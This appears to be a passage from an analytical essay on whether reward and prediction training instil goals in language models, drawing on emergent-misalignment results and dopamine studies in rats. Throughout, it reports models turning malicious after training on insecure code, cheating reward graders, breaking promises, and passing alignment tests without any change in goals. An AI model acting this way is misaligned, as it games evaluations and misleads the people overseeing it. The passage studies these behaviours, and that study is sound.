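A harmful action can come from a mistaken belief. OpenAI describes models that correctly recognise a test of alignment but wrongly conclude that it rewards obedience to dangerous instructions. Training such a model to refuse might correct its belief about the test without changing its interest in reward. The model would then behave well in similar tests, and its developers could easily mistake this for a change in its goals.

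Emergent misalignment is harder to fit into the scheme because training on prediction changed how the models behaved. A defender could reply that the models acquired only a belief about which character was speaking. After training on insecure code, a model predicts that the assistant will be malicious and writes what a malicious assistant would write. That may well be true, but it doesn't keep beliefs separate from motives. When a language model writes as the assistant, its prediction of what the assistant will say is also what it does, so a belief about the character has the same effect as a motive.

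It is less clear that these models acquired goals. Most of the evidence consists of answers to questions, and bad advice about making money doesn't show that a model will keep pursuing harm when its first attempt fails. The experiments are strong evidence that prediction can shape an agent's dispositions, but weaker evidence that it can give the agent goals. The versions of gpt-oss-120b trained to please a particular party come a little closer to having a goal, because after learning by imitating examples, they adapted their coding style to new descriptions of that party's tastes. However, Højmark and colleagues caution that so little training probably instils surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

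Reward can affect what a model knows. According to Højmark and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 distinguished internally between tasks that were easy and hard to cheat on, and the distinction grew during reinforcement learning. A belief about which tasks are easy to cheat on is useful mainly because of the reward.

### What the dopamine findings add

These results, including how often the o3 checkpoints broke their promises, would be the same even if dopamine neurons signalled only reward prediction errors. The experiments with rats and mice are not evidence about artificial networks, so they can inform the debate about AI only by analogy.

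Bursts from the same dopamine neurons could teach rats that one sound followed another, or get them to return to a lever, depending on what else was happening. The effect of a single-number signal therefore depends on the system that receives it. The analogy with AI training supports the modest conclusion that knowing such a signal trained an agent is not enough to determine the agent's goals. This fits Turner's view, but inoculation prompting supports it more directly, since giving models permission to cheat changes what they learn from being rewarded for cheating.

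Rats learned about the clicks and the siren from dopamine stimulation without becoming willing to work for the clicks. This is a poor reason to think that an AI system can learn all about its grader from reward without coming to want the grader's approval. That may be possible, but the late o3 checkpoint is a reason to doubt it.

The analogy would hold only if the signals had the same function in both systems. In the blocking experiment, the stimulation coincided with a sound that the rat had not caused, whereas a language model's reward follows the model's own answer and makes that answer more likely.

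How each system selects which connections to change would also matter, since dopamine is a much less precise signal than the corrections from backpropagation. The rats' indifference to the clicks may depend on that difference, or on having separate circuits for knowledge and motivation. If so, the result should apply only to agents built similarly.

Researchers could test this in artificial agents, whose connections they can control. They could train two agents to predict neutral sounds and choose actions, one with shared connections for both tasks and one with separate connections. Both agents would receive an artificial burst of positive error whenever a particular sound occurred, regardless of what they were doing. The researchers would then check whether each agent had learned what preceded the sound and whether it would work to hear it. If only the agent with shared connections learned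 to work for the sound, the rats' behaviour would be a useful guide to agents that keep prediction and action separate, but a poor guide to language models, which use the same weights for both.
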